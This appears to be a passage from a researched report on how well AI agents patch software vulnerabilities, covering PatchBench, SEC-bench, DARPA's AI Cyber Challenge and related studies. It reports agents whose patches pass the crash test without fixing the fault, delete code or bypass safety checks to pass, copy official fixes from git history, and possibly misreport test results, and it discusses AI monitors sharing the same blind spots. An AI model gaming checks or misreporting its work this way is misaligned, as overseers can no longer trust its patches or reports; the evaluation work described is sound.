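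Teams that fix their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic says customers used Claude Security, its tool for scanning code and proposing fixes, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. These companies had employees who knew the code and could approve a change, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer, and the models were not obviously better at writing patches for the companies. The figures count patches that companies accepted, so they don't show how many were correct.

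Imperfect patches also add to the delay. Stenberg writes that some of the patches proposed for the 45 findings in November were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to study the long report and write the fix. In May he had made a similar observation about AI tools in general. Even so, curl's small team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, which suggests that imperfect patches need not stop a project with experienced people available.

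Providing engineers as well as patches may help. Trail of Bits, a security firm whose engineers submit fixes to open-source projects, lists 466 merged fixes for 2,036 reported bugs, or 23%, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. Merged fixes can still contain regressions. The two programmes cover different projects and periods, so the engineers may not explain the whole difference. A fairer test would be to send similar flaws to similar projects, with and without a proposed patch, and measure the hours maintainers spent on each.

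Faster triage by AI alone would shift the backlog to maintainers without reducing it. If the firms' confirmation rate held for the roughly 28,000 waiting candidates, sending them all out at once would give maintainers about 1,600 false reports and more than 26,000 real bugs of uncertain importance. Maintainers already do much of the triage themselves, because almost two thirds of the reports they have received so far came without a firm's review.

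### Fixes that have not reached users

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and cautions that users may not have installed it. Even an urgent fix can take weeks to release. Curl's security team confirmed the high-severity upload flaw within hours of receiving the report on September 15. The maintainers shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six, but did not publish the new version until October 14 because they did not want to introduce further mistakes by rushing.

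Many users stay on a stable branch of a program, an older version that receives fixes but few other changes, because new features might break something they depend on. Someone has to backport each fix, or adapt it to the older code, because a change that works in the new version may not work in the old one. In October 2026 Trail of Bits counted known vulnerabilities that remained unfixed in stable branches of Linux, and its work there produced 149 backported fixes. Fixes for these flaws already existed in newer code, so finding the flaws again would not have helped.

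Other programs may also contain their own copies of the faulty code. In one post, Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company whose scanner had correctly identified an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows machines as vulnerable. Newer versions were available, but the curl project could not safely replace the file. Thousands of Windows applications include the library, each with a build made by its own developers, and the wrong version could crash the application. The company had to find out which application had installed the file, then get an update from that application's developers.

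## PatchBench: patches that stop the crash but do not fix the fault

Project Glasswing's dashboard counts the flaws that maintainers patched, but not how many of the patches were correct. Checking correctness requires more testing after a patch stops the crash. Researchers at the University of Maryland did this in September 2026 with *PatchBench*, which gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs to fix. The best three agents stopped the reported crash in over 97% of the tasks, but their patches passed every check in fewer than 60%.

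### A crash far from its cause

When a C program misuses memory during testing, a tool called a sanitizer stops it and prints a crash report. The report lists the function that was running, the function that called it, and so on back to the start of the program. This list is a natural place to look for the fault, but a function that produced bad data and finished before the crash will not be on it.

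CVE-2022-1276 was a flaw of this kind in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. The compiler and virtual machine have to follow the same rule for arguments, the values that a program passes to a function. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in a separate slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array, or list, that takes up one slot.

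The crash happened in four steps:

1. A program assigned a new value to part of a string, using 13 ordinary arguments. A keyword argument and the new value brought the total to 15.
2. The compiler should have packed the arguments once there were 13 ordinary ones, but one line of its code compared the number with 14. It left them in separate slots.
3. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, so it treated the first slot as the location of a packed array.
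4. The slot held an ordinary value, so the virtual machine read from the wrong part of memory and crashed.

The crash report pointed to the virtual machine, but the mistake was in the compiler, and mruby's developers corrected it there. An agent instead patched the virtual machine to read the slot only if it held an array. The PoC no longer crashed mruby, but a similar assignment to part of an array still did, because other routines in the virtual machine read arguments without this check. The patch could also silently produce wrong results. If the first argument was an array, the check would pass, and the virtual machine would treat that array's contents as the full list of arguments.

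### Building the tasks

The mruby patch comes from SEC-bench, the older benchmark that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost solved. SEC-bench tests a patch by rerunning one PoC. *PatchBench* reports that 81% of Codex's patches on SEC-bench changed a function listed in the crash report. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers made their fix outside the functions listed in the crash report, yet 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks changed a listed function and passed.

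For their own benchmark, the Maryland researchers therefore chose only flaws whose true fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. They also listed the functions active when the program first reached the code that the developers later fixed, and those active at the crash. They kept a flaw only if at most half of the distinct functions across the two lists appeared on both. If each list had six functions and four of them were on both, there would be eight distinct functions, and the flaw would be kept because exactly half were shared.

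All the flaws were old and public, so the models might have seen the fixes in training. To make a remembered fix useless, the researchers moved each flaw into newer code. They reversed the developers' fix to get a change that introduces the flaw, and searched the project's history for the newest version where that change could still be applied. Then they rewrote the surrounding code without changing its behavior, for instance by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function.

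Each task also needed a reference patch to compare with the agents' patches. The developers' own patches were not always good enough. One supposed fix for Skia, a graphics library, only changed how the test program interpreted its input, which stopped the PoC from working. The researchers discarded such tasks and removed unrelated changes from the other patches by hand. The final set had 213 tasks from 32 projects. In each task, the agent received the code, the PoC, the crash report and commands for rebuilding the program and rerunning the PoC. It had no web access and could spend up to $5.

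### Three levels of checking

The first check uses the original PoC, and the second uses other inputs that trigger the same flaw. The researchers found these inputs by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. One fuzzer stayed close to the path that the PoC takes through the program, and another explored more widely. They ran each fuzzer for ten minutes and kept the inputs that crashed the flawed program but not the version with the reference patch. The first fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, and the second found a median of four. A patch fails this security check if any of the inputs still causes a memory error.

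The third level tests whether the patched program still behaves as it should. On harmless inputs, which crash neither the flawed program nor the reference version, the patched program must produce the same output as the reference version without new memory errors. It must also pass every one of the project's unit tests (small tests of individual parts) that the reference version passes.

Of the two bad patches for the photo viewer, the one that blocks a single caption length would fail the second check, and the one that deletes captions would fail the third.

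### Results for the 11 agents

OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run different models. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the top three systems from AIxCC, a US government competition in automated security. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Agent | Passed PoC | Passed security check | Passed behaviour check | Passed everything | Share of PoC-passing patches that passed everything |
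|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 53% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% | 52% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% | 57% |
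| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% | 59% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% | 44% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 44% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% | 55% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% | 64% |

On average, the agents passed the PoC test in 83.1% of tasks and passed all the checks in 45.3%, so testing with the PoC alone would inflate their scores by a factor of 1.83. It would also rank them in the wrong order, since GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

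Changed behaviour was a bigger problem for Codex than remaining crashes. In 22.5% of tasks its patch passed the security check but failed the behaviour check, and in 11.7% it passed the behaviour check but failed the security check. Of the 81 Codex patches that passed the PoC but failed a later check, 41 had the same weakness as the mruby patch: they only added a local guard, such as a size check, near the crash site. Some patches by other agents did more damage. Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, a tool that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

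No agent solved 67 of the tasks. Codex solved 126 of the other 146, so an overseer who ran all 11 agents and always picked the right patch would get only 20 more fixes than one who ran Codex alone. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased its solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

### The chance that a patch is correct

An overseer who has just watched a patch pass the PoC wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Every patch that passes all the checks has also passed the PoC, so the calculation is simple:

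P(correct | passed PoC) = P(correct) / P(passed PoC)

Codex's patches passed the PoC on 97.2% of tasks and were correct on 59.2%, so 61% of the patches that passed were correct (126 of 207). The same calculation with the average rates for all 11 agents gives 54.5%.

RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks but has the highest figure in the last column, 64%. Its lead over Codex there is too small to mean much with so few patches, but RoboDuck clearly produced fewer false successes (36, compared with 81 for Codex). This is partly because RoboDuck lets the model end a run without a patch, for instance when it lacks confidence. By the method used earlier for Agents X and Y, RoboDuck's failures would take less time in total than Codex's if a false success took more than 2.4 times as long to deal with as an open failure. However, the overseer would also get 63 fewer correct patches from RoboDuck.

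These percentages count every patch that passes all the checks as correct, so they are slightly too high. The researchers reviewed accepted patches by hand and found that about 7% of those from Codex and Atlantis left part of the root cause in place. Correcting for this would lower Codex's 61% to about 57%. *PatchIsland* (2026) also warns that automatic checks cannot guarantee that a patch to large, complex software is correct.

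On the other hand, PatchBench's tasks are unusually hard. Every one has a fix outside the crash report, compared with fewer than a third of the tasks in SEC-bench. A patch that passes the PoC is probably more likely to be correct if the flaw is an ordinary one. Newer models may also do better. In November, *CWE-bench* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of single attempts, even though it had to find the flaws as well as fix them. CWE-bench uses different tasks, so this result does not show how Opus 5.5 would score on PatchBench.

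### Could the checks reject correct patches?

Most flaws can be fixed well in more than one way, so comparing a patch with a single reference could penalise other good fixes. The risk is greatest when the comparison is based on the patches' text. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *PATCHEVAL* that a patch may look like the developers' and still leave the vulnerability open, or look quite different and be correct.

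PatchBench instead compares what the patched program does with what a reference version does. On a crashing input, the patched program may either reject the input or process it safely. On a harmless input, its final output has to match the reference, but the steps that produce it can differ. The researchers ran the reference version three times and discarded any input whose output varied between runs.

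Some risk remains that the output comparison rejects valid patches, because fuzzers produce many strange inputs that no user would supply. Two programmers might reasonably handle a slightly malformed image file differently. To see whether this mattered, the researchers examined all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison. None had properly fixed the vulnerability, but the comparison may still have rejected a few valid patches from the other ten agents.

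The main result would hold even if every patch that failed only the output comparison were correct. The average solve rate would rise by 8.1 points to 53.4%, but 36% of the patches that passed the PoC would still be wrong.

CWE-bench's researchers had panels of AI judges examine patches, then reviewed the cases in which the judges and the automatic checks disagreed. When a check had failed a valid repair because it assumed the structure of the reference patch, they replaced it with one that tested behaviour. When a check had accepted an incomplete repair, they added more attacks.

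### Memorised patches

To measure how far memory might explain SEC-bench's high scores, the Maryland researchers created a similarity score called DiffBLEU, which compares an agent's patch with the developers':

DiffBLEU = 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2D

A measures how many short sequences of code in the agent's edits also appear in the developers' edits. B does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as "if" and "while". C compares the structure of the code around the edits, and D compares how data moves between variables in that code. The score ignores comments and the wording of messages, and treats an added line as different from a deleted one. If A and B were both 0.9, C were 0.7 and D were 0.6, the score would be 0.80.

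The researchers counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. They chose this threshold using 100 patches that three of them had labelled by hand, then tested it on another 100. Every patch above the threshold was in fact very similar to the developers', as were 1.1% of those below it.

On SEC-bench, 22.0% of the patches from Codex, 27.7% from Claude Code and 24.3% from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash were above the threshold, an average of about 25%. When the same three models worked alone, with only the relevant code and the crash report, the average was 11%. The researchers suggest that the agents' better access to the code helps the models recall what they saw in training.

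Similarity alone does not prove memorisation, because a programmer who has never seen the official fix for a missing size check may write almost the same line. But on PatchBench, where the researchers had altered the code, at most 1.4% of each of the three agents' patches exceeded the similarity threshold. Codex had none, even though it solved 126 tasks. If agents often arrived at the developers' fix by reasoning, some of Codex's patches should have resembled the reference patches. This favours memorisation as the explanation, although PatchBench's flaws are also harder and may have fewer obvious fixes.

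The agents may also have looked up some of the answers. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) found that SEC-bench leaves each project's full git history readable by agents. This record of past changes can include the official fix. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent searched the history for an earlier related fix and copied it almost line for line. A model working alone has no history to search, which could explain part of the increase from 11% to 25%.

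Even if a copied patch correctly fixes the old flaw, it is little evidence of how the agent would handle a new one, for which no official fix exists. An overseer who relied on SEC-bench scores would therefore expect too much from agents on newly discovered flaws.

### Tests that developers wrote for the fix

When developers fix a bug, they often add a new test that specifies how the program should behave afterwards. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to check patches for 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects. The patches came from three repair systems, each run with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 2,952 patches that passed the proof-of-concept (PoC) test and the project's existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

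One of the flaws was in PHP, a programming language common on websites. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints, and it crashed on some mixed-type endpoints because it treated both as text. A repair system made the function report an error unless both endpoints were text. The patch stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. But range() should accept a mixture such as the number 9.9 and the text "0", and count down from 9.9 to 0.9. The patch failed the developers' new test, which checks for this behavior.

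Of the 1,250 failures, 680 broke a rule about how the software should behave, as the PHP patch did, and another 515 changed the wrong function. Retrying would often not have helped. For 59 of the vulnerabilities, the systems produced patches that passed the basic tests, but none passed the new ones.

Yu and colleagues also compared the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests with the developers' own. About 74% were equivalent. Another 10% bypassed a safety check, for example by deleting the line that stops the program when something is wrong. Excluding those leaves 1,530 sound patches out of the original 2,952, or 52%. The similarity to PatchBench's 54.5% is partly a coincidence, because Yu and colleagues used older models and did not select flaws whose causes were far from the crash.

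Le and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, repeated the exercise with newer models and 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust.

| Model | Passed PoC | Passed developers' new tests | Share of PoC-passing patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

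The newest model was better on both measures, and a patch that passed the PoC was also more likely to be correct. Existing tests hardly helped separate good patches from bad ones, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

Developers' tests can be too strict. One test for the Python language requires a specific type of error, so a patch that safely reported another type would fail. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a lower limit on the quality of the patches. They also found a correct patch that failed because the agent had edited the same test file as the developers, and the grading program could not combine the two versions. Their grader now restores the original test files first.

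### When the model cannot run the exploit

The agents in PatchBench could rerun the PoC as often as they liked and stop once the crash was gone. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) tested one of Google's Gemini Flash models without letting it run anything. The model received vulnerable Java code and the name of the flaw type, and returned a patched version. It wrote 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities.

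Only 79 patches (24.8%) blocked the exploit and passed the project's tests. 164 did neither, 42 did not compile, and 33 passed the tests but did not block the exploit. One blocked the exploit but broke something else.

The model was much worse than PatchBench's agents at blocking exploits, but 79 of the 80 patches that did block one also passed the project's tests. One likely reason so many passed is that the model could not keep adjusting a patch until the exploit failed. If so, blocking the PoC is weaker evidence of a real fix when the agent has been able to run it. However, the two studies' tests also differed. Many of the Java study's exploit tests came from the developers' fixes and may be harder to pass with a superficial patch, while its checks on behaviour were less thorough than PatchBench's.

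The project's existing tests were a poor guide to security. Of the 112 patches they would have accepted, 33 (29%) were still exploitable. Patches for permission flaws were especially misleading, as seven of the 20 worked normally but remained insecure.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

A patch that passes every test still has to satisfy the people who maintain the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined this step for ordinary bug fixes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All the patches in the main comparison had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems.

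The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR scored agents relative to this baseline, so an approval rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others because they were wordy or did not follow the project's style, so this does not mean that half the patches were wrong. The 68% baseline also shows how much maintainers' decisions vary. The automatic tests seldom seemed too strict. In a check of 27 issues for which an AI patch had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one.

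The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer objects. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality and style problems. Another round of editing is enough to fix a wordy patch, but to fix the mruby patch, a reviewer would have to notice that the real mistake was in a different part of the program.

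## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: full pipelines with built-in checks

PatchBench's agents started with a known flaw and a PoC, but AI systems in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) had to find vulnerabilities, prove them with a PoC and patch them without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised the two-year competition. Seven of the 42 original teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025.

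Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the final in *SoK*. They are a different group from the one behind BountyBench, and several of them belonged to the winning team. The systems ran for about 143 hours on open-source programs in C and Java, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of which they wrote by hand so that models could not have memorised the fixes. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

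### How the scoring rewarded accuracy

A PoC was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. A system could earn another point by correctly judging whether a code scanner's report described a real flaw. It could earn up to 7 more by linking a PoC, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw, but it lost points for a wrong link. Late submissions earned as little as half the points.

To test a patch, the organisers used every team's PoCs for that flaw as well as their own, so a patch that blocked only one input was likely to fail. They also multiplied each system's score on a challenge by

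accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A system with 90% correct submissions lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%.

A few mistakes therefore lower the score very little. Suppose a system had earned 16 points in a challenge by proving and patching two flaws. A wrong fifth submission would lower r to 80% and reduce the score by about 0.03 points, while a correct patch for a third flaw could add 6. Even a patch with a 1% chance of being right would be worth submitting. A maintainer would want much better odds, because reading a bad patch takes time.

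Making many mistakes did lower a team's score substantially. Only 44% of submissions from Theori, a security company, were correct. It lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the penalties, Theori would have come second. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million.

### Results by stage

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The 68% is a share of the flaws planted, although the announcement describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The systems patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

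In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The share of flaws found rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final, while the share of found flaws that were patched rose only from 68% to 80%. The two rounds used different flaws, and the semifinal accepted patches only for flaws that the same system had found.

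The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, along with 11 patches. All 11 patches were for Java programs, which left the six real flaws in C programs unpatched. Three of the patches fixed flaws for which the system had no PoC, so dividing 11 by 18 would not give a clean success rate. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patched.

These totals combine seven systems, and no single system came close to them. The table takes each system's totals from the winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), and patch accuracy from Zhang and colleagues.

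| Team | Flaws found | Flaws patched correctly | Share of found flaws patched | Share of submitted patches counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 72% | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 68% | 79% |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 59% | 32% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 50% | 23% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 39% | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 7% | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% |

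The teams rank very differently in the last two columns. Every patch that counted for Shellphish was correct, but it left most of the flaws it found unpatched. Theori fixed nearly twice as many flaws but also submitted 43 patches that were wrong or redundant. An overseer with little time for review might prefer Shellphish's system, and one with plenty of reviewers might prefer Theori's.

Some of the low numbers have little to do with AI. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner, but a bug in its submission software held back its patches. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final. When given a PoC in laboratory tests, two fairly simple agents patched nine flaws that no competing system had fixed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to missing PoCs, time limits and crashes.

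### Inside the winning system

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built Atlantis, a system that also appears in PatchBench's results. Atlantis used separate modules for finding flaws, patching them and judging scanner reports, and a manager program passed work between the modules.

The discovery modules combined fuzzers with language models. When a module produced a PoC, the manager replayed it in a copy of the organisers' environment to confirm the crash. If the task concerned a recent change to a program, the manager also confirmed that the PoC did not crash the older version. It then compared crash reports to remove duplicates.

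The patching module tried its earlier patches on each new PoC. If one of them stopped the crash, the module treated the flaw as already fixed. Otherwise it gave the PoC to several agents that used different models and methods. A patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass the available tests, and it could not alter the programs used for testing. Atlantis submitted the first patch that met these conditions. Kim and colleagues decided against having a model choose among several patches, because early submissions scored more and a stalled agent could have delayed the rest.

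The patching module received 117 PoCs, which it reduced to 45 apparently distinct flaws. It produced plausible patches for 42 of them, and the organisers gave credit for 31 after manual inspection. They did not disclose why the other 11 received no credit.

Trying old patches on new PoCs saves work, but a bad patch can hide other flaws. If a patch disabled an entire feature, it would block the PoCs for every other flaw in that feature, and Atlantis would discard them as duplicates. Those flaws would return once someone restored the feature.

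Atlantis was equally strict about triage, calling a scanner's report valid only when a PoC or patch supported it. It judged eight of the 13 reports this way and got six right. The systems from 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish relied mainly on a model's judgement. 42-b3yond-6ug's got ten of the 13 right and Shellphish's got nine. Eight of the reports were valid, so a system that called every report valid would have got eight right, almost as many as these two.

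### Where the 16% to 38% comes from

*PatchBench* cites the competition study for the claim that 16% to 38% of patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The 16% and 38% figures measure different things.

The 16% matches Atlantis's record in the final, where six of its 37 counted patches were incorrect. The competition's rules also classed some redundant patches as inaccurate, so the 16% may not count only bad fixes.

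The 38% comes from a laboratory test of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues gave it a PoC for each of the 63 planted flaws. For 53 of them, it wrote a patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the tests, but two reviewers found that 20 of those patches didn't fix the flaw properly. MultiRetrieval, one of the agents from Atlantis, did worse, with 26 of 57 patches (46%) failing to fix the flaw properly.

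One patch for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. The library calculates some colours from neighbouring pixels, which the patch handled incorrectly, and no test covered this. The two agents used about $340 of model time, while the manual review needed to find such mistakes took two person-weeks.

### Ten coding agents in 2026

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test on the same 63 flaws with the agents available that February. It covered Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Pro. It also covered Copilot, which can run models from several companies, with each of the five models, for a total of ten configurations and 630 patches.

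Each agent received the code, the PoC and the crash report, and had up to three attempts per flaw. After each attempt, a program applied the patch, compiled the code, ran the project's tests and replayed the PoC. If any step failed, the agent saw the error and tried again. The researchers then read all 630 final patches and had a second person check 456 of them. They called a patch "semantically incorrect" if it passed the automatic checks but did not properly fix the flaw or broke something else.

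The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 flaws (71%), compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test, but about 20% of the patches that passed the checks were wrong. The weakest configuration fixed about 36 flaws, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong.

Based on these rounded figures, about 56 patches from a top configuration passed the automatic checks, compared with about 60 from the weakest. An overseer who saw only the pass rates might have chosen the weakest one.

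The choice of model mattered more than the software around it. Copilot did slightly better than Codex CLI when both ran GPT-5.3 Codex. On BountyBench, by contrast, the surrounding software greatly affected o3's patching score. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few patches may be due to chance. Newer models, which may have lower error rates, have since replaced all five.

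In total, 145 patches were semantically incorrect. The most common problem, in 55 cases, was that the patch changed the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly added a check for missing data but also made the function stop early, so it skipped work it still needed to do. Another 38 patches treated the symptom but not the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. In four cases, the reviewers could not agree on whether the patch was correct.

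### Combining several agents

Atlantis had used several agents in the final because each could fix flaws that the others missed. Together they produced plausible patches for 42 flaws, while the best single agent managed 29. Missing logs make the exact difference uncertain, and plausible patches may not be correct.

Accepting the first patch that passes the checks can increase the number of false successes. Suppose that on a hard flaw, each agent has a 10% chance of writing a correct patch, a 30% chance of writing a wrong one that passes, and a 60% chance of failing visibly. If up to five agents try in turn until one's patch passes, and their results are independent, the chance of a correct patch rises from 10% to 23%, the chance of a wrong patch that passes rises from 30% to 69%, and the chance of a visible failure falls from 60% to 8%.

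In 2026 Team Atlanta tested another method. It collected patches from several agents, kept those that had passed the automatic checks, and asked Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex to choose the one most likely to be correct. The team told Copilot that some patches might be wrong but gave it no other guidance. People had already reviewed every patch, so the team could measure how often Copilot chose a correct one.

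They tried groups of three to ten agents. On flaws for which at least one agent had written a wrong patch, the selector's choices were better than the best single agent's at every group size except seven and eight, where the two tied. Across all the flaws, selection matched or beat the best agent in the group. Groups of three gave the best results on average, and larger groups cost more without reliably improving results.

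Even a small gain is useful, because an overseer facing a new flaw does not know which agent will do best on it. Team Atlanta suggests that seeing the patches side by side helps, since a patch that fixes the cause often looks simpler than one that adds several checks around the crash. But if every patch in the group is wrong, the selector will pick a wrong one.

### Errors that survive a check

Automatic checks remove the failures that someone has turned into a test. They stop a patch that does not compile before it reaches a reviewer, but they miss one that subtly changes an image's colours. As the checks improve, a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to notice.

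This affects how much an overseer can expect from the next reviewer. Suppose that of 100 patches, 50 are correct, 30 have obvious errors and 20 have subtle ones. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones.

| | Reviewer alone | After an automatic check removes the obvious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patches to review | 100 | 70 |
| Wrong patches among them | 50 | 20 |
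| Wrong patches caught by the reviewer | 33 (66%) | 6 (30%) |
| Wrong patches accepted | 17 | 14 |

The automatic check is worth having, since it saves the reviewer from reading 30 patches and slightly reduces the number of bad patches that get through. But the share of bad patches the reviewer catches falls from 66% to 30%, even though the reviewer is no less careful. An overseer who still expected the reviewer to catch 66% would predict about seven bad patches among those accepted, half the true number.

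The remaining errors are hardest to notice for a reviewer who looks at the same evidence as the automatic check, such as whether the crash still occurs, but someone who knows how the program should behave may notice them quickly.

### When a second model helps

A second model could read each patch before a person does. Its value depends mainly on how often it approves wrong patches that the other checks missed. Suppose 20% of the patches that pass those checks are wrong, and the second model approves 95% of the correct ones. If it approves 30% of the wrong ones, only 7% of the patches it approves will be wrong. If it approves 90% of the wrong ones because it makes the same mistakes as the first model, the figure will be 19%, barely below the original 20%.

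Team Atlanta's results suggest that agents often fail on the same flaws. The 145 wrong patches fell on only 34 of the 63 flaws, an average of more than four each. If they had been spread at random across the ten configurations and 63 flaws, about 58 flaws would have received at least one. Some flaws are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even if the agents reasoned differently. But in at least two cases, many agents made the same specific mistake.

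One case involved Wireshark, which reads data packets from a network. Each packet includes its own length, which an attacker can falsify. The flaw was that Wireshark relied on this length when handling memory, and many agents wrote patches that still did so. The other case involved Log4j2, a Java logging library with a feature that can fetch objects from remote servers. The correct fix was to turn the feature off, but many agents only restricted it to certain protocols. A second model that made the same mistake would probably approve either patch.

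Using a model from another company does not rule this out. On average, more than four of the ten configurations failed on each flaw. No company's models ran in more than four configurations, so models from at least two companies must have failed on the same flaw at least once.

A second model is more useful if it gathers new evidence. It could write new inputs and run them on the patched program, or look up how the program is supposed to treat a packet's stated length. The competition's organisers got new evidence by testing each patch with other teams' PoCs. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. This may help explain its perfect record, although Zhang and colleagues think the particular flaws it patched also contributed. Fuzzing mainly exposes remaining crashes, so it would not have caught the wrong colours in libavif.

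Repeating a check adds much less. Atlantis's agents tested their own patches against the PoC, and the patching module then repeated the test. The second run could catch an agent that had skipped the test or misreported the result, but a wrong patch that had actually passed the first time would normally pass again.

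## The 1Password patching study and its critics

Team Atlanta's researchers read all 630 of their patches by hand. In August 2026 Off-by-1 Labs, a new research team at the password-manager company 1Password, published a study with ten times as many patches and had AI models do most of the grading. The models graded 26% of the patches as clean fixes. Less than six weeks later, Trail of Bits used the same data to reply that 86% of the patches written under reasonable conditions had blocked the exploit.

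### Six vulnerabilities and 6,480 patches

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The acronym is their name for patches that look like fixes but contain defects. They chose six serious open-source vulnerabilities whose official fixes substantially changed several files, functions or code paths.

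| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain full control from an ordinary account | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome | Escape the sandbox that isolates web pages | 8.3 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a message server | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Spring AI, a toolkit for Java applications | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
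| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Run code through instructions hidden in text the agent reads | 10.0 |

These vulnerabilities became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted flaws too new for the models to have memorised the fixes. A model could still look up an official fix during the test, so the researchers used software to check the record of each run, and it flagged 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official patch.

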